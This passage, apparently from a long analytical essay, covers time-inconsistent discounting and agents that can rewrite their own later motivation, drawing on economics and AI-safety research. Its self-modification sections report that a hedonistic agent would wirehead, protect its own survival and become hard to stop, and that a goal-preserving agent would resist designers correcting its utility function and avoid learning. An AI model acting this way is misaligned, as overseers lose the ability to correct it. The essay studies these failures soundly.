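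She has become much more patient about waiting ten years, but her earlier and later selves still agree. At ten she already gave age sixty 0.69 of the weight of age fifty, the same ratio she uses at fifty. Her patience at each age compares the present with a later date, and the present moves as she ages. Agreement depends on how she weighs the same two dates from different ages. *Hyperbolic discounting may be time consistent* (Drouhin 2009) likewise gives special hyperbolic discount functions that are time consistent, contrary to the usual reading of Strotz.

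Some growth in patience makes earlier and later selves disagree. Lattimore and Hutter remark that children plan a few months ahead, while adults think about retirement. If a child gives no weight to anything after next summer, a later self with proportional weights must also give those years no weight. To agree with an adult self who plans for retirement, the child would already have to give retirement a little weight, in the same proportion to other future times as the adult does.

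The traveller fails for a similar reason. On day one she gives days two and three equal weight, but on day two she gives day three half the weight of day two. Her selves would have agreed if she had halved the weight of later days only on day one, foreseen that this impatience would pass, and then weighed days two and three equally.

### Weights that nearly agree

Exact proportionality is a lot to ask, so it matters what happens when selves come close. Lattimore and Hutter measure the difference between two selves by taking the absolute difference between their weights on each date they both still face and adding these up. If momentary utility lies between 0 and 1, the first self's loss from its successors' departures is at most the sum of the differences between each self and the next. (The sum can stop at a date after which nothing matters much to the first self.)

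Suppose an agent discounts by a factor of 0.9 per step but can look only fifty steps ahead. As time passes, it gives weight to dates it previously ignored, so its weights are not quite consistent. This theorem limits the resulting loss to at most about 0.05, out of a possible total of about 9. Rounding errors in the weights are harmless for the same reason.

The bound allows differences between neighbouring selves to add up, and Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which they do. A worker can start a job on any of eleven days. The job pays almost 1 unit a day from the day she starts, and very slightly more per day the later she starts. Each of her selves ignores the present day and gives full weight to every later day up to the eleventh. The first self plans to start tomorrow and earn nearly 10 units. When tomorrow comes, she again prefers to start the next day. Each self's weights differ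 from the next self's on only one day, but the repeated delays lose everything the first self hoped to earn.

These results suggest that departures from consistent weights are not all equally serious. The paper on temporal neutrality compares someone who discounts by 5 per cent at every step with someone who does so at every step except one, where she discounts by 4.99 per cent. In principle, a trader who knew about that step could exploit her. It is hard to see why the second person should worry about this unless she expects to meet such a trader.

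### Replanning, commitment and consistent planning

An agent whose weights do lead to disagreement can respond in the three ways that Hu and Zhou distinguish: naive, pre-committed and sophisticated. All three go back to Strotz, who called the naive consumer a "spendthrift" and the sophisticated one's method "consistent planning". For the traveller who halves every later day, they give these results:

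| Traveller | Spending on the three days | Total by day one's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | 5.33, 5.33, 1.33 | 5.196 |
| Naive | 5.33, 6.27, 0.39 | 5.127 |
| Consistent planner | 5.48, 6.14, 0.38 | 5.128 |

Naive replanning does her little harm, but it can leave an agent with nothing. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the agent can stop at any step and collect a reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. It cares equally about the present step and the next one, and not at all about anything later. At each step it prefers to wait for the slightly larger next reward, so it never stops and never collects anything. An exponential discounter with a discount factor of 0.9 would stop at the third step.

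Commitment lets the day-one traveller carry out the plan she prefers. She would pay up to 0.31 of her twelve units for a lock on her purse that enforced it, rather than rely on consistent planning. Strotz saw many real cases of people paying for commitment, such as by joining savings clubs with poor rates of return, and he took his own nine-month salary in twelve instalments. He thought commitment would be more common if people were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Since they aren't, they will also pay to keep their options open.

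But the lock benefits only the self that buys it. By day two's weights, the committed plan gives 5.20 over the last two days, compared with 5.32 if she could divide the same money herself. Strotz compared a person over time to a family of brothers who control an estate in turn. Each year the eldest dies and the next takes over. Strotz doubted that we could say whose wishes should prevail. He tentatively suggested letting people make only binding commitments that take effect at least a couple of years later, because they judge fairly between two distant dates but not between now and later.

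In Strotz's continuous-time version of consistent planning, the consumer replaces his true weights on future dates with exponential weights that keep falling at the true weights' initial rate. For a hyperbolic discounter with κ = 0.1 per year, the true weight on a date twenty years away is 1/3, and the replacement weight is about 0.14. He gives the distant future less weight than he would like because he cannot rely on himself to stick to a plan that gives it more.

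In Strotz's derivation, each self can rearrange consumption only within a brief interval over which total consumption is fixed. He acknowledged in a footnote that the theory becomes more complicated if each self chooses how much to consume in its own period, as the traveller does. Later economists have mostly treated that problem as a game among successive selves and looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which no self could gain by changing only its own choices at any point the game might reach.

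The traveller can find hers by working backwards. On day two she will spend 16/17 of whatever she has and pass on 1/17. Her day-two self is indifferent between spending the last unit and passing it on, but her day-one self values passing it on twice as much. So each extra unit that she leaves on day one is worth 1 + 1/17 times what it would be worth if she spent it all on day two. Balbus, Reffett and Woźny (2022), in *Time Consistent Policies and Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting*, derive this correction for a saver with an interest rate r:

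u′(c₁) / [βδu′(c₂)] = 1 + r + (1/β − 1) × (share of an extra unit that the second self passes on).

The factor δ discounts each period exponentially, and β applies one further discount to everything after the present. The traveller has β = ½, δ = 1 and r = 0. If β = 1, the correction disappears. The second self then does what the first self would have done, as the principle of optimality requires, so the first self doesn't have to consider how the second will divide the money.

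We can't always detect such disagreement from behaviour. If spending c gave the traveller w ln c instead of w√c, she would spend 4.8, 5.76 and 1.44 whether she was naive or a consistent planner. A person with unchanging weights could choose the same amounts. Selden and Wei give conditions under which an unchanging utility can represent such a plan, and naive and sophisticated choices also coincide under those conditions.

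### What an equilibrium gives up

Lattimore and Hutter use a small game to show what can be lost in equilibrium. The first self can take 4 units of reward and end the game, or take 1 unit and let the second self choose. The second self can then take 3 units and end the game, or take 1 unit and receive 3 more at the third step. The first self weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2, and the second self weights rewards at the last two steps by 3 and 1.

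| Rewards at the three steps | Value to first self | Value to second self |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

The first self would most like 1, 1, 3, which is worth 9 to it. But it knows that the second self would choose 1, 3, 0 instead if it got the chance, so the first self takes the 4 units and settles for 8.

If the second self's tempting reward is 1 instead of 3, the second self will continue to the third step, so the first self hands over and gets its 9. Both 4, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 3 are available in each version, but the agent gets 4, 0, 0 when the tempting reward is 3 and 1, 1, 3 when it is 1. No single set of weights can explain both choices. Lattimore and Hutter use this to prove that an equilibrium among selves can differ from every policy that maximises a weighted sum. In such an equilibrium, the agent as a whole has no weighted sum as its lifetime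 utility, even though each of its selves has one.

There may also be several equilibria. In the example with rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, stopping at every odd step is one equilibrium and stopping at every even step is another. The first self waits for the 2/3 if it expects the second to stop, and takes the 1/2 if it expects the second to continue, since it cares about nothing after the second step. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self can pick the better equilibrium because it moves first, but they regard the general problem of choosing among equilibria as surprisingly neglected.

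Strotz wanted the best plan that the later selves would follow. Balbus and colleagues explain that such a plan is always an equilibrium of some game, but that an equilibrium may not be the best plan of this kind. Much can depend on whether a later self that is indifferent between two actions chooses the one an earlier self prefers. Some problems have no best equilibrium.

### Selves that do not trust each other

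Selves that agree about weights may still fail to cooperate. *Identities as Schelling Fences for Embedded Agents*, a recent online essay, describes selves that share one reward function and one exponential discount factor but are still stuck in a bad pattern. In its informal example, Dean works late every night. He would do better to rest and start fresh in the morning, but he doesn't believe that tomorrow's self would use the rest to work hard.

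In one example of such a pattern, an agent can take 0, 1 or 2 units each day and has a discount factor of 0.9. Every self expects that if any self takes something other than 1, all later selves will take 0 forever. Taking 1 every day is worth 10, while a self that takes 2 gets 2 and then nothing. So every self takes 1, correctly predicting what the others would do, although taking 2 every day would be worth 20 to each of them.

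The trap depends on a threat that the later selves have no reason to carry out. If one self took 2, the next would be expected to take 0, but it would do better to take 2 as well, whatever its successors did. Subgame perfection rules out threats like this. Lattimore and Hutter show that when the selves' weights are consistent, every subgame-perfect equilibrium is worth as much as the best plan. The essay's author grants that the threat is not credible in this sense, but points out that people do punish themselves and each other when doing so no longer benefits them. A person who sees herself as unreliable may actually keep to a harsh regime after one lapse.

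The essay's proposed remedy is a shared identity. A recovering alcoholic need not calculate how one drink would affect her later selves' confidence, because being sober has become part of who she is and she expects her later selves to feel the same. This seems psychologically plausible, but as a theory it is still a conjecture, and the same mechanism could also sustain the harsh regime.

### Counting a later self's whole well-being

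So far, each self has cared about the momentary utility of later times. An agent that wants to serve its later selves might also care about their overall well-being, including how they feel about their own futures. In *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue that any truly forward-looking agent must do this, and that doing so makes the agent time inconsistent.

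Galperti and Strulovici imagine that you have won a trip to Hawaii in two weeks' time. With exponential discounting, and nothing else going on, your well-being is δ²u today and δu next week, where u is the momentary utility of the trip. So the trip makes you better off next week, before you leave. They think you should care today about your well-being next week and at every later time, not just about the trip itself.

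Suppose an agent lives for three days and each self adds to its momentary utility half of the next self's well-being and a quarter of the well-being of the self after that. Write u₁, u₂ and u₃ for the momentary utilities and W₁, W₂ and W₃ for well-being. Then

- W₃ = u₃,
- W₂ = u₂ + ½u₃,
- W₁ = u₁ + ½W₂ + ¼W₃ = u₁ + ½u₂ + ½u₃.

These are the weights of the traveller who halves the weight of every later day. Her first self cares about day three both directly and because her second self cares about it, while her second self cares about it only directly. So the first self wants to save more for day three than the second self is willing to save.

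Galperti and Strulovici prove more generally that an agent whose selves all have the same preferences is time consistent if and only if each self's well-being depends only on its present consumption and, positively, on the next self's well-being. An exponential discounter meets this condition because her well-being is u₁ + δW₂, the same form as the Bellman equation. They call her "myopically" forward-looking and compare her to grandparents who care about you only because your happiness makes your parents happy.

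The argument also gives an unusual explanation of present bias. If a self gives weight γαⁿ to its well-being n periods ahead, then it gives momentary utility n periods ahead the weight βδⁿ, with

β = γ/(1 + γ) and δ = (1 + γ)α.

Since β is always below 1, the agent appears to favour the present. Galperti and Strulovici use an earlier estimate of β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, which gives γ = 2.33 and α = 0.285. The weights on well-being one, two and three periods ahead are then about 0.67, 0.19 and 0.05. Apparent impulsiveness could therefore come from concern for later selves.

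Galperti and Strulovici (2017), in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, apply the same reasoning to families. A grandmother who cares directly about her granddaughter thinks her son should leave the girl more than he wants to, although in his place she would do as he does. They conclude that time inconsistency is weaker evidence of irrationality than economists usually assume. But the direction of the disagreement depends on whose well-being counts. *Future-biased intergenerational altruism* (Gonzalez, Lazkano and Smulders, 2017) finds the opposite bias, increasing impatience, when generations overlap and people care about their immediate ancestors as well as their descendants.

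Given this result, an agent that wants to serve its later selves faces a trade-off. If it counts each later self's whole well-being, it will give distant days more weight than those selves do, and so will want to overrule them. If it counts each moment only once, with proportional weights, its selves can agree, but it ignores part of what its later selves consider their own well-being.

Counting each moment once seems the better policy for a consistently motivated agent. If the second self enjoys looking forward to day three, that enjoyment belongs in day two's momentary utility. Galperti and Strulovici say they mean only concern for the future in its own right, not feelings of this kind. But it is unclear why day three should matter more to the first self just because the second self also cares about it. The first self already counts day three directly, and under proportional weights it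 gives day three the same weight relative to day two as the second self will.

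## What does an agent do when it can change its own later motivation?

When selves disagreed about how to weight the future, an earlier self could bind a later one or plan around it, but could not change what it wanted. The piano lover could also do that, with her pill and her hypnosis. What an agent does with this power depends on which motivation it uses to judge the result, and on whether it foresees how its altered self will act.

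### Choosing the next utility function

In Everitt and colleagues' 2016 model, an action at time t is a pair (ǎₜ, uₜ₊₁), where ǎₜ acts on the world and uₜ₊₁ is the utility function the agent picks for its next step. An agent that wants to keep its motivation unchanged picks uₜ₊₁ = uₜ. The agent may pick any available function at any step, without penalty. In a second version of the model, the agent picks its next policy directly.

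Momentary utility lies between 0 and 1, and a constant factor γ discounts each further step, so the total utility of a life is at most 1/(1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues also assume that modifications have no direct effects, meaning that the utility of a history and the probability of the next percept depend on what the agent has done and observed in the world, not on which functions it has installed in itself.

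One example is a program that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface and earns a reward for legal moves and for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, the program can type a certain command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always equals 1.

The agent might value an action in three ways. Let h be the history after the action and the percept that follows it, and let Vₜ(h, π) be the value, according to the function uₜ, of following policy π from then on.

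- A hedonistic agent maximises E[uₜ₊₁(h) + γV(h)], where V(h) scores each later step by whatever function the agent then has.
- An ignorant agent maximises E[uₜ(h) + γVₜ(h, π)], where π is its present policy.
- A realistic agent maximises E[uₜ(h) + γVₜ(h, πₜ₊₁)], where πₜ₊₁ is the policy it will actually follow after the modification.

The hedonistic agent follows the own-time rule, and the other two follow the present-motivation rule.

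### What each agent does

The hedonistic chess program types the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a utility function that always equals 1 is available, a policy that installs it at every step is optimal for a hedonistic agent, whatever else the policy does. This is because no policy can earn more than 1 per step, and this one earns 1 at every step. With γ = 0.9, its value is 10 even if the program never plays another legal move. In the worst case they foresee, such an agent still cares about its own survival, because it must exist to receive its utility, and becomes hard to stop.

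An ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself. It gives the same value to two policies that always act the same way in the world but install different successors at one step. This is because it predicts its future moves from its present policy, and by assumption neither the percepts nor the utilities depend on the modification. The chess program has no reason to type a command that wrecks its ability to play, but it also has no reason to refrain if typing the command doesn't lower the utility it expects.

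The theorem about realistic agents matters most for goal preservation. If the first policy, π₁, is optimal by the realistic value function, then at every later step, whatever percepts have arrived, the policy in force picks an action exactly as good by the original function u₁ as the one π₁ would have picked. The proof is by induction.

1. The first action is optimal by u₁, by assumption.
2. Suppose the policy in force at time t also acts optimally by u₁, and consider a successor that would act worse than π₁ after some percept.
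3. The agent gives every percept some probability, so this lapse lowers the expected value of installing that successor. Better play after other percepts cannot make up for it, because nothing beats π₁ there.
4. Installing π₁ would therefore be better, so the agent does not install the inferior successor. The next policy acts optimally too, and the argument repeats.

Everitt and colleagues describe such a policy as "essentially non-modifying". The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster while playing the same moves. It may also install a successor that would blunder in positions the game will never reach, since the theorem covers only the histories that actually occur. The theorem guarantees the quality of the agent's actions as measured by u₁, but not that the agent will keep u₁. The program could replace its desire to win with a desire to make exactly the moves that a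 program with the original desire would make.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a weaker result. His agent also chooses an action and a successor policy at each step, and he shows that the best such policy, π\*, always chooses itself as successor. Suppose π\* would gain by choosing some other policy π′ as successor. Then π′ must be worth more than π\* after at least one observation. Both get the same utility for the history so far, so π′ must make a better choice of action and successor. This contradicts the definition of π\*, which makes the best possible choice.

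This argument needs a convention for ties. Hibbard's agent changes policy only for a strict improvement, because any other change would not be worth the effort. Everitt and colleagues object that without this convention, the result shows only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, while other optimal policies might. The convention would even keep an ignorant agent from modifying itself, although that agent sees nothing wrong with wrecking its own program. Their own theorem lets the agent break ties in any way, so it covers every optimal policy.

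### Where the guarantee runs out

Both results apply to agents whose motivation changes only if they choose to change it. Everitt and colleagues leave out changes that come from elsewhere, such as the piano lover's change of taste. A realistic agent in her position would install today's utility function for tomorrow, as the hypnosis did. Realistic agents make sure that their successors act well by the present function, and sometimes they must intervene to do so, so the theorem doesn't show that they leave their motivation alone.

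Everitt and colleagues point out two problems for designers of such agents. If the designers specified u₁ wrongly and try to correct it, the agent will resist. If they meant the utility function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent will prefer to change itself so that it no longer learns.

Hibbard also assumes a constant discount factor, and concludes that the agent will change neither its utility function nor its discounting. This conclusion depends on the constant discount factor. A hyperbolic discounter who plans to wait for the $110 knows that her later self will take the $100, and she would rewrite that self's weights if she could.

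The assumption that modifications have no direct effects can fail when others can observe an agent's motivation. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers an artificial agent whose utility function is at least partly visible to others. Such an agent might change its function in order to bargain, make believable promises or threats, or resist blackmail. For example, a blackmailer will probably leave alone someone who would rather see her secrets published than pay. Someone who would pay can therefore benefit, by her current standards, from becoming such a person. *Model-based Utility Functions* explicitly rules this out by assuming that the environment cannot read the agent's program.

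Finally, both proofs need an agent that optimises perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent that may settle for an action worth up to ε less than the best. Without self-modification, the possible damage does not build up over time. With it, the value that the agent may have lost by step t, measured from that step onwards, can be about

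min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

The loss grows exponentially because the agent discounts the future. A successor that will do badly thirty steps from now looks only slightly worse today, so the difference can fall within the agent's margin of error. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, a thousandth of the most the agent could ever get, the formula allows a loss of about 0.2 at step 30 and a loss of everything by step 67.

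An agent that optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or a slightly wrong discount factor does not deteriorate in this way. Being able to modify itself does not increase the most it can lose, because it never installs a successor that it considers worse. Tětek and colleagues stress that their results for imperfect optimisers describe the worst case, and that such agents may do better. Still, the worst case shows that the guarantee for perfectly rational agents does not hold even approximately for all nearly rational ones.

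### The Simpleton Gambit

The idea of tempting an agent to change itself goes back to *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011). Orseau and Ring used a scenario called the Simpleton Gambit to examine whether various kinds of agent would modify themselves to their own detriment. In this scenario, the agent gets maximal utility from then on if it agrees to become a simpleton, which repeats one default action forever.

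In a 2012 online essay, *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch put the offer to three agents whose utility function may change from step to step. Agent 1 optimises its present function and acts as if it will always do so. Agent 2 anticipates the changes and adds up the utility it will experience at each step, measured by the function it has at that step. Agent 3 scores the whole history by the function it will have at the end. Agents 1 and 2 correspond closely to the ignorant and hedonistic agents.

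In the comments, a reader proposed a fourth agent, which judges the future by its current utility function but predicts its later choices using the utility functions it will have then. This is in effect the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues described four years later. The reader compared it to a set of agents, one for each utility function, playing a game with each other.

To see how they differ, suppose that an agent has the present step and ten more, without discounting. It earns 0.6 per step by working. If it accepts the gambit, it earns nothing in the present step and then repeats the default action for the other ten. Each repetition is worth 0.1 under its present function and 1 under its new function, which gives everything the same value.

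| Agent | Value of accepting | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 + 10 × 0.6 = 6.0 | 6.6 | Refuse |
| Agent 2 | 0 + 10 × 1 = 10.0 | 6.6 | Accept |
| Agent 3 | 11 × 1 = 11.0 | 6.6 | Accept |
| Fourth agent | 0 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 | 6.6 | Refuse |

Agent 3 counts the present step at 1 as well, because the simpleton it becomes will look back on that step with complete satisfaction. It therefore always accepts. Agent 2 weighs what it gives up now against the bliss to come, and with these numbers it accepts whenever at least two steps remain after the present one.

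Agent 1 refuses for a poor reason. It expects to go on working whether or not it accepts, so it counts only the 0.6 it would lose today. If accepting gave it 0.7 immediately, Agent 1 would value accepting at 6.7 and refusing at 6.6, so it would accept and then spend ten steps doing something it now considers almost worthless. The fourth agent would still refuse, because it would value refusing at 6.6 and accepting at only 1.7.

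Heinisch rejected Agent 1 because it plans around opportunities that it will predictably not take, and Agent 3 because it would accept such bargains whenever it could. That left Agent 2, and Heinisch invited readers to point out its flaws. One reader replied that Agent 2 would steer itself towards utility functions that are easy to satisfy if it had any influence over which functions it would get. Heinisch agreed that it would do so if enough steps remained. The hedonistic theorem later confirmed a more general form of the reader's suspicion.

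In another commenter's game, the fourth agent faces a change that it did not choose. It picks A or B twice. Its present utility function assigns 10 to the sequence AA, −1 to AB, 0 to BA and 1 to BB. Before the second choice, a program will alter the function so that AA is worth −1 and AB 10, with the other two unchanged. If the agent starts with A, its later self will choose B, which is worth −1 by the present function. If it starts with B, its later self will choose B again, which is worth 1. So it starts with B. Agent 1 would start with A, expecting 10, and get −1. The fourth agent accepts 1 only because it can't stop the program, and it would give up as much as 9 units of utility to stop it if it could.

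According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, a short reference entry, a utility-maximising agent would accept the gambit because accepting results in the highest possible utility. That is true if the promised reward ranks high on the agent's present utility function, as it would for a machine that cares only about reward. But the fourth agent in the version above would not accept, even though it maximises utility as consistently as the others do. "The highest possible utility" has no definite meaning until someone specifies whose utility function is used to measure it.

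### Consumers who foresee their own tastes

Economists faced the same choice when they modelled addiction. Gary Becker, who had earlier argued alongside George Stigler that tastes do not change, published a theory of rational addiction with Kevin Murphy in 1988. A consumer's momentary utility u(c, S) depends on present consumption c and on a stock S of past consumption, which grows as she consumes and decays when she stops. She knows this and chooses the best consumption path for her whole life. In older models of habit, past consumption also shapes present taste, but the consumer ignores her own effect on her later tastes.

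Suppose each unit consumed adds one unit to the stock and costs her p in utility from other things. The consumer who foresees her tastes consumes up to the point where

∂u/∂c + ∂V/∂S = p,

where V is the value of the rest of her life. The consumer who takes them as given leaves out ∂V/∂S. To the extent that S stands for what she will want, this is the alteration term from the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. (Past smoking also damages the lungs, which is a change of state, and Becker would have counted the whole of S that way.) The term is negative for a harmful habit and positive for something like music, which a person may take up partly for the sake of the taste she will acquire.

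For example, suppose a consumer values smoking today at 4 and abstaining at 0. If she abstains today, tomorrow will be worth 10 without a cigarette and 9 with one. If she smokes today, she will crave cigarettes tomorrow, and tomorrow will be worth 2 without one and 5 with one. If she foresees the craving, she compares 4 + 5 = 9 from smoking with 0 + 10 = 10 from abstaining, and abstains. If she assumes that smoking today won't change her taste tomorrow, she expects 4 + 10 = 14 from smoking, so she smokes and ends up with 9.

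Foresight does not always keep the first consumer from becoming addicted. If smoking today were worth 6, her total from smoking would be 11, and she would smoke too. The two consumers would then respond differently to an announced tax. If the government plans to add a cost of 3 to tomorrow's cigarettes, the first consumer's total from smoking today falls to 8, and she abstains. The other consumer expects not to want cigarettes tomorrow, so the tax doesn't affect what she does today.

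Real people probably fall in between. Psychologists and economists have described a "projection bias", in which people expect their future preferences to be more like their present ones than they turn out to be.

The rational addict takes her tastes into account by the own-time rule, so she would take a drug if it left her later selves sufficiently content. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, gives a different reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. The drug would alter his motives so that he no longer valued his health or his relations with his wife, and that would be bad for things he cares about now. This reason would apply even if he would be perfectly happy as an addict. It seems closer to how most people think about hard drugs, though it is less convincing as a reason for someone to refuse to try classical music because she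 doesn't like it now.

### Why people might misjudge their later satisfaction

The psychologists Schkade and Kahneman found that Californians are no happier than anyone else, although people thinking of moving there expect to be much happier, mostly because of the weather. Robson and Samuelson (2011) start from this finding in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*. They distinguish decision utility, which guides a choice, from experienced utility, which a person gets after choosing, and ask why natural selection would have produced both.

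In the model, an agent makes one choice in each of two periods, and its fitness depends on those choices and on luck. Circumstances change too fast for selection to fix the choices themselves, but selection can shape how strongly the agent feels about fitness. Two physical limits make this difficult. Feelings have a maximum and a minimum intensity, so utility must lie between 0 and 1, and the agent tends to confuse options whose utilities are very close. The best utility function is therefore very steep around the levels of fitness at stake and flat elsewhere. Those levels change after the first period, so the steep part should move with them.

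Suppose a good first choice yields 10 units of fitness and a bad one 6, and the best second choice adds about 5 in either case, depending on luck. The best first-period function jumps from 0 to 1 at a total of 15. A good first choice then has an even chance of reaching the jump, while a bad one would need a lot of luck. In the second period, the jump stays at 15 if the first choice yielded 10, but moves to 11 if it yielded 6. Either way, the agent now has an even chance of being satisfied and a strong reason to make the best second choice.

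If the agent foresaw this adjustment and maximised the satisfaction it would eventually experience, it would be indifferent between good and bad first choices, because both would give it an expected utility of ½. Robson and Samuelson conclude that naive agents, which do not anticipate the adjustment, are fitter. For example, a person who believes that a better job will make her happier works for it, gets it, and then gets used to it.

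This agent does well despite its ignorance, whereas ignorance was a danger to the chess program. The adjustment in this model never misleads the later self about what to do, because it changes the standard of satisfaction but still favours the choice with the highest fitness. For the same reason, naivety does not seem strictly necessary. An agent that foresaw the adjustment but kept judging by its first-period utility, as the fourth agent does, would make the same choices. Adopting the later standard would ruin its incentives.

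If satisfaction resets after every choice, it is a poor measure of whether the choice was good. This gives a reason to doubt that a person who always chose what would most satisfy her later self would be choosing well. It doesn't imply that people should trust their decision utilities, since natural selection favours fitness, which need not be anyone's own goal.

### Two treatments for the traveller

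The traveller with twelve units to spend over three days, and wants of strength 1, 2 and 1, could get a total of 8.49. Suppose the treatment that raises her day-two want to 3 costs two units instead of one. If she buys it, she has ten units left and her best total under the own-time rule is √(10 × 11) = 10.49, so she still buys it. She then spends 0.91, 8.18 and 0.91 on the three days.

By her original wants, this spending is worth only √0.91 + 2√8.18 + √0.91 = 7.63. Most of the drop from 8.49 comes from the two units the treatment cost, since ten units could have given her at most 7.75 by those wants. The remaining 0.12 is lost because her stronger want leads her to spend more on day two than her original wants would justify. Under the own-time rule she would pay up to 5.45 units for the treatment, nearly half of her money. At that price, the trip would be worth 6.17 by her original wants.

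Now suppose she follows the present-motivation rule instead. On day one her want has strength 1, and she judges all three days by it. Ideally she would spend 4 units a day, for a total of 3√4 = 6. But she knows that on day two her want will have risen to 2 and she will spend four-fifths of the remaining money. If she leaves s units, she values her later spending at √(4s/5) + √(s/5), so the best total she can reach is √33.6, or about 5.80.

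A second treatment, which would stop her want from rising, now becomes attractive. With it, her later self would divide the money evenly, as she would like, and she would pay up to 0.8 units for that. At a price of half a unit, her total is √(3 × 11.5) = 5.87. If she paid and the treatment failed, her total would be 5.67, which is less than if she hadn't bought it. So the treatment's appeal depends on an alteration incentive of about 5.87 − 5.67 = 0.20, just as the first treatment's depended on one of 10.49 − 7.75 = 2.74.

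After either treatment, the traveller carries out her plan without regret, because she chose a treatment that makes her later self agree with it. She is not consistently motivated in either case. Under the own-time rule she gains by acquiring wants that yield more utility, and under the present-motivation rule she gains by keeping the wants she has. Neither rule is therefore enough to make an agent that can change its later motivation serve the wants it would otherwise have had.

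## Can an agent serve its later motivations without gaining from changing them?

The fixed-path rule led the piano lover to buy paints, but gave her no reason to take the pill or have herself hypnotised. It scores each day t by her default motivation, dₜ, and not by the motivation that an option would produce. But that motivation still affects how she behaves, and so what happens, which means she can gain from changing it in this one way.

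### Fixing the forecast as well as the score

Suppose her day of painting is worth 10 because she will waste part of it online, and a full day at the easel would be worth 12. A drug taken today would keep her at the easel by making her crave painting, but she would lose the 1 unit she gets from today. By her default motivation, the paints and the drug together are worth 0 + 12 = 12, which is more than the 1 + 10 = 11 for the paints alone. If the drug had no effect on her wants, the total with the drug would be 10. She therefore has an alteration incentive of 2, which is enough to change her choice.

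Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, close this gap by holding motivation fixed in the forecast too. Their subject is machines that might manipulate people's preferences. They call such preferences a "delicate" part of the world, because it is hard to say which preferences are good ones and easy to do harm by influencing them on purpose. Write Z for the delicate part, and Z(ā) for what it would be if the agent took a default action ā. The agent picks the action a with the highest expected value of

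U(a, Z(ā)),

the utility that a would bring if the delicate part developed as it would after ā. No action can raise this number by way of Z, since Z(ā) does not depend on a. The piano lover would assess the drug as if she were still going to waste part of the day, get a total of 10, and decline it. This has a cost, which Carroll and colleagues point out: an agent that holds the path fixed gives up on improving wants beyond what would have happened anyway. The painter might have been grateful for the drug.

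Farquhar and colleagues test the idea on a simulated agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way is worth 1. The short way is worth 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and gets 10, while one that plans as if the person will stay put goes the long way. If this second agent sometimes acts at random, it occasionally knocks the person in by accident and then takes the short way. Similarly, an agent that plans as if its wants will follow their default path can still respond if they change for some other reason.

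Farquhar and colleagues' other experiment simulates a system that recommends articles to users, who become more interested in the topics they see. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift but did not stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. So an agent with no incentive to change motivations may still change them. The researchers accept that their method is safe only where such side effects are unlikely to do harm.

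### Inaction and natural drift

The method needs a path of wants, and according to Farquhar and colleagues the most principled choice is to work out how wants would develop under some trustworthy default policy. If that policy is to do nothing, written a₀, then dₜ = mₜ(a₀), which is also the path Carroll and colleagues use. This is clear enough for the piano lover's two days. But if the student who expects to want a steady income at forty did nothing for twenty years, she would lose her friends and her home, and what she then wanted would be a poor guide to how she should plan.

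Alternatively, the student can use natural drift, forecasting each dₜ₊₁ from dₜ alone based on what she knows about how tastes like hers usually change. Farquhar and colleagues offer this as a rougher method for cases where nobody can simulate the default policy. It gives the student a plausible forecast of the motivations she should provide for at forty. However, most people like her took jobs and many had children, so the average change in tastes already reflects those choices. If she lives very differently, she will have provided for motivations she doesn't end up having.

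The agent's own actions can also move its real wants off the fixed path. Derek, the would-be poet, would keep his ambition if nobody helped him act on it. An assistant that serves the wants he would have on the path of inaction should therefore make him a poet and keep him at it, although in the example of Carroll and colleagues he would then value every further step at −10.

A student deciding whether to take a summer job on a farm has a similar problem. The job is worth 5 to her, and a summer at home is worth 3. In the autumn she will live in the city or the country. By default she will value the city at 8 and the country at 4, but a summer on the farm would change these values to 3 and 9. The best plan when scored by the path of inaction is to take the job and then live in the city, for a total of 5 + 8 = 13. A summer at home followed by the city totals 3 + 8 = 11.

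When autumn comes, she loves the country. If she keeps using the original path, she will live in the city to satisfy wants she would have had, which scores only 3 by the wants she actually has. If she starts a new path from her present wants, as the agent in the ice cream example does, she will move to the country. This serves her later self better but abandons the plan, and by the original path it totals only 5 + 4 = 9, less than if she had stayed at home. Holding a path fixed therefore removes the incentive to alter motivations, but when actions have side effects on motivation, the agent must give up either agreement with its plan or its later self's actual wants.

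Carroll and colleagues propose an objective that avoids the conflict by ruling out side effects:

maximise Σₜ u(xₜ(a), mₜ(a)), subject to mₜ(a) = mₜ(a₀) at every t.

The own-time and fixed-path rules agree under this constraint. The piano lover still buys paints, and the student stays at home. But in most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine, the constraint rules out every policy except doing nothing.

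### A path that the plan itself produces

The student could instead look for a plan that is best by the very motivations it will give her. Such a plan a\* is a fixed point, and satisfies

Σₜ u(xₜ(a\*), mₜ(a\*)) ≥ Σₜ u(xₜ(a), mₜ(a\*)) for every option a.

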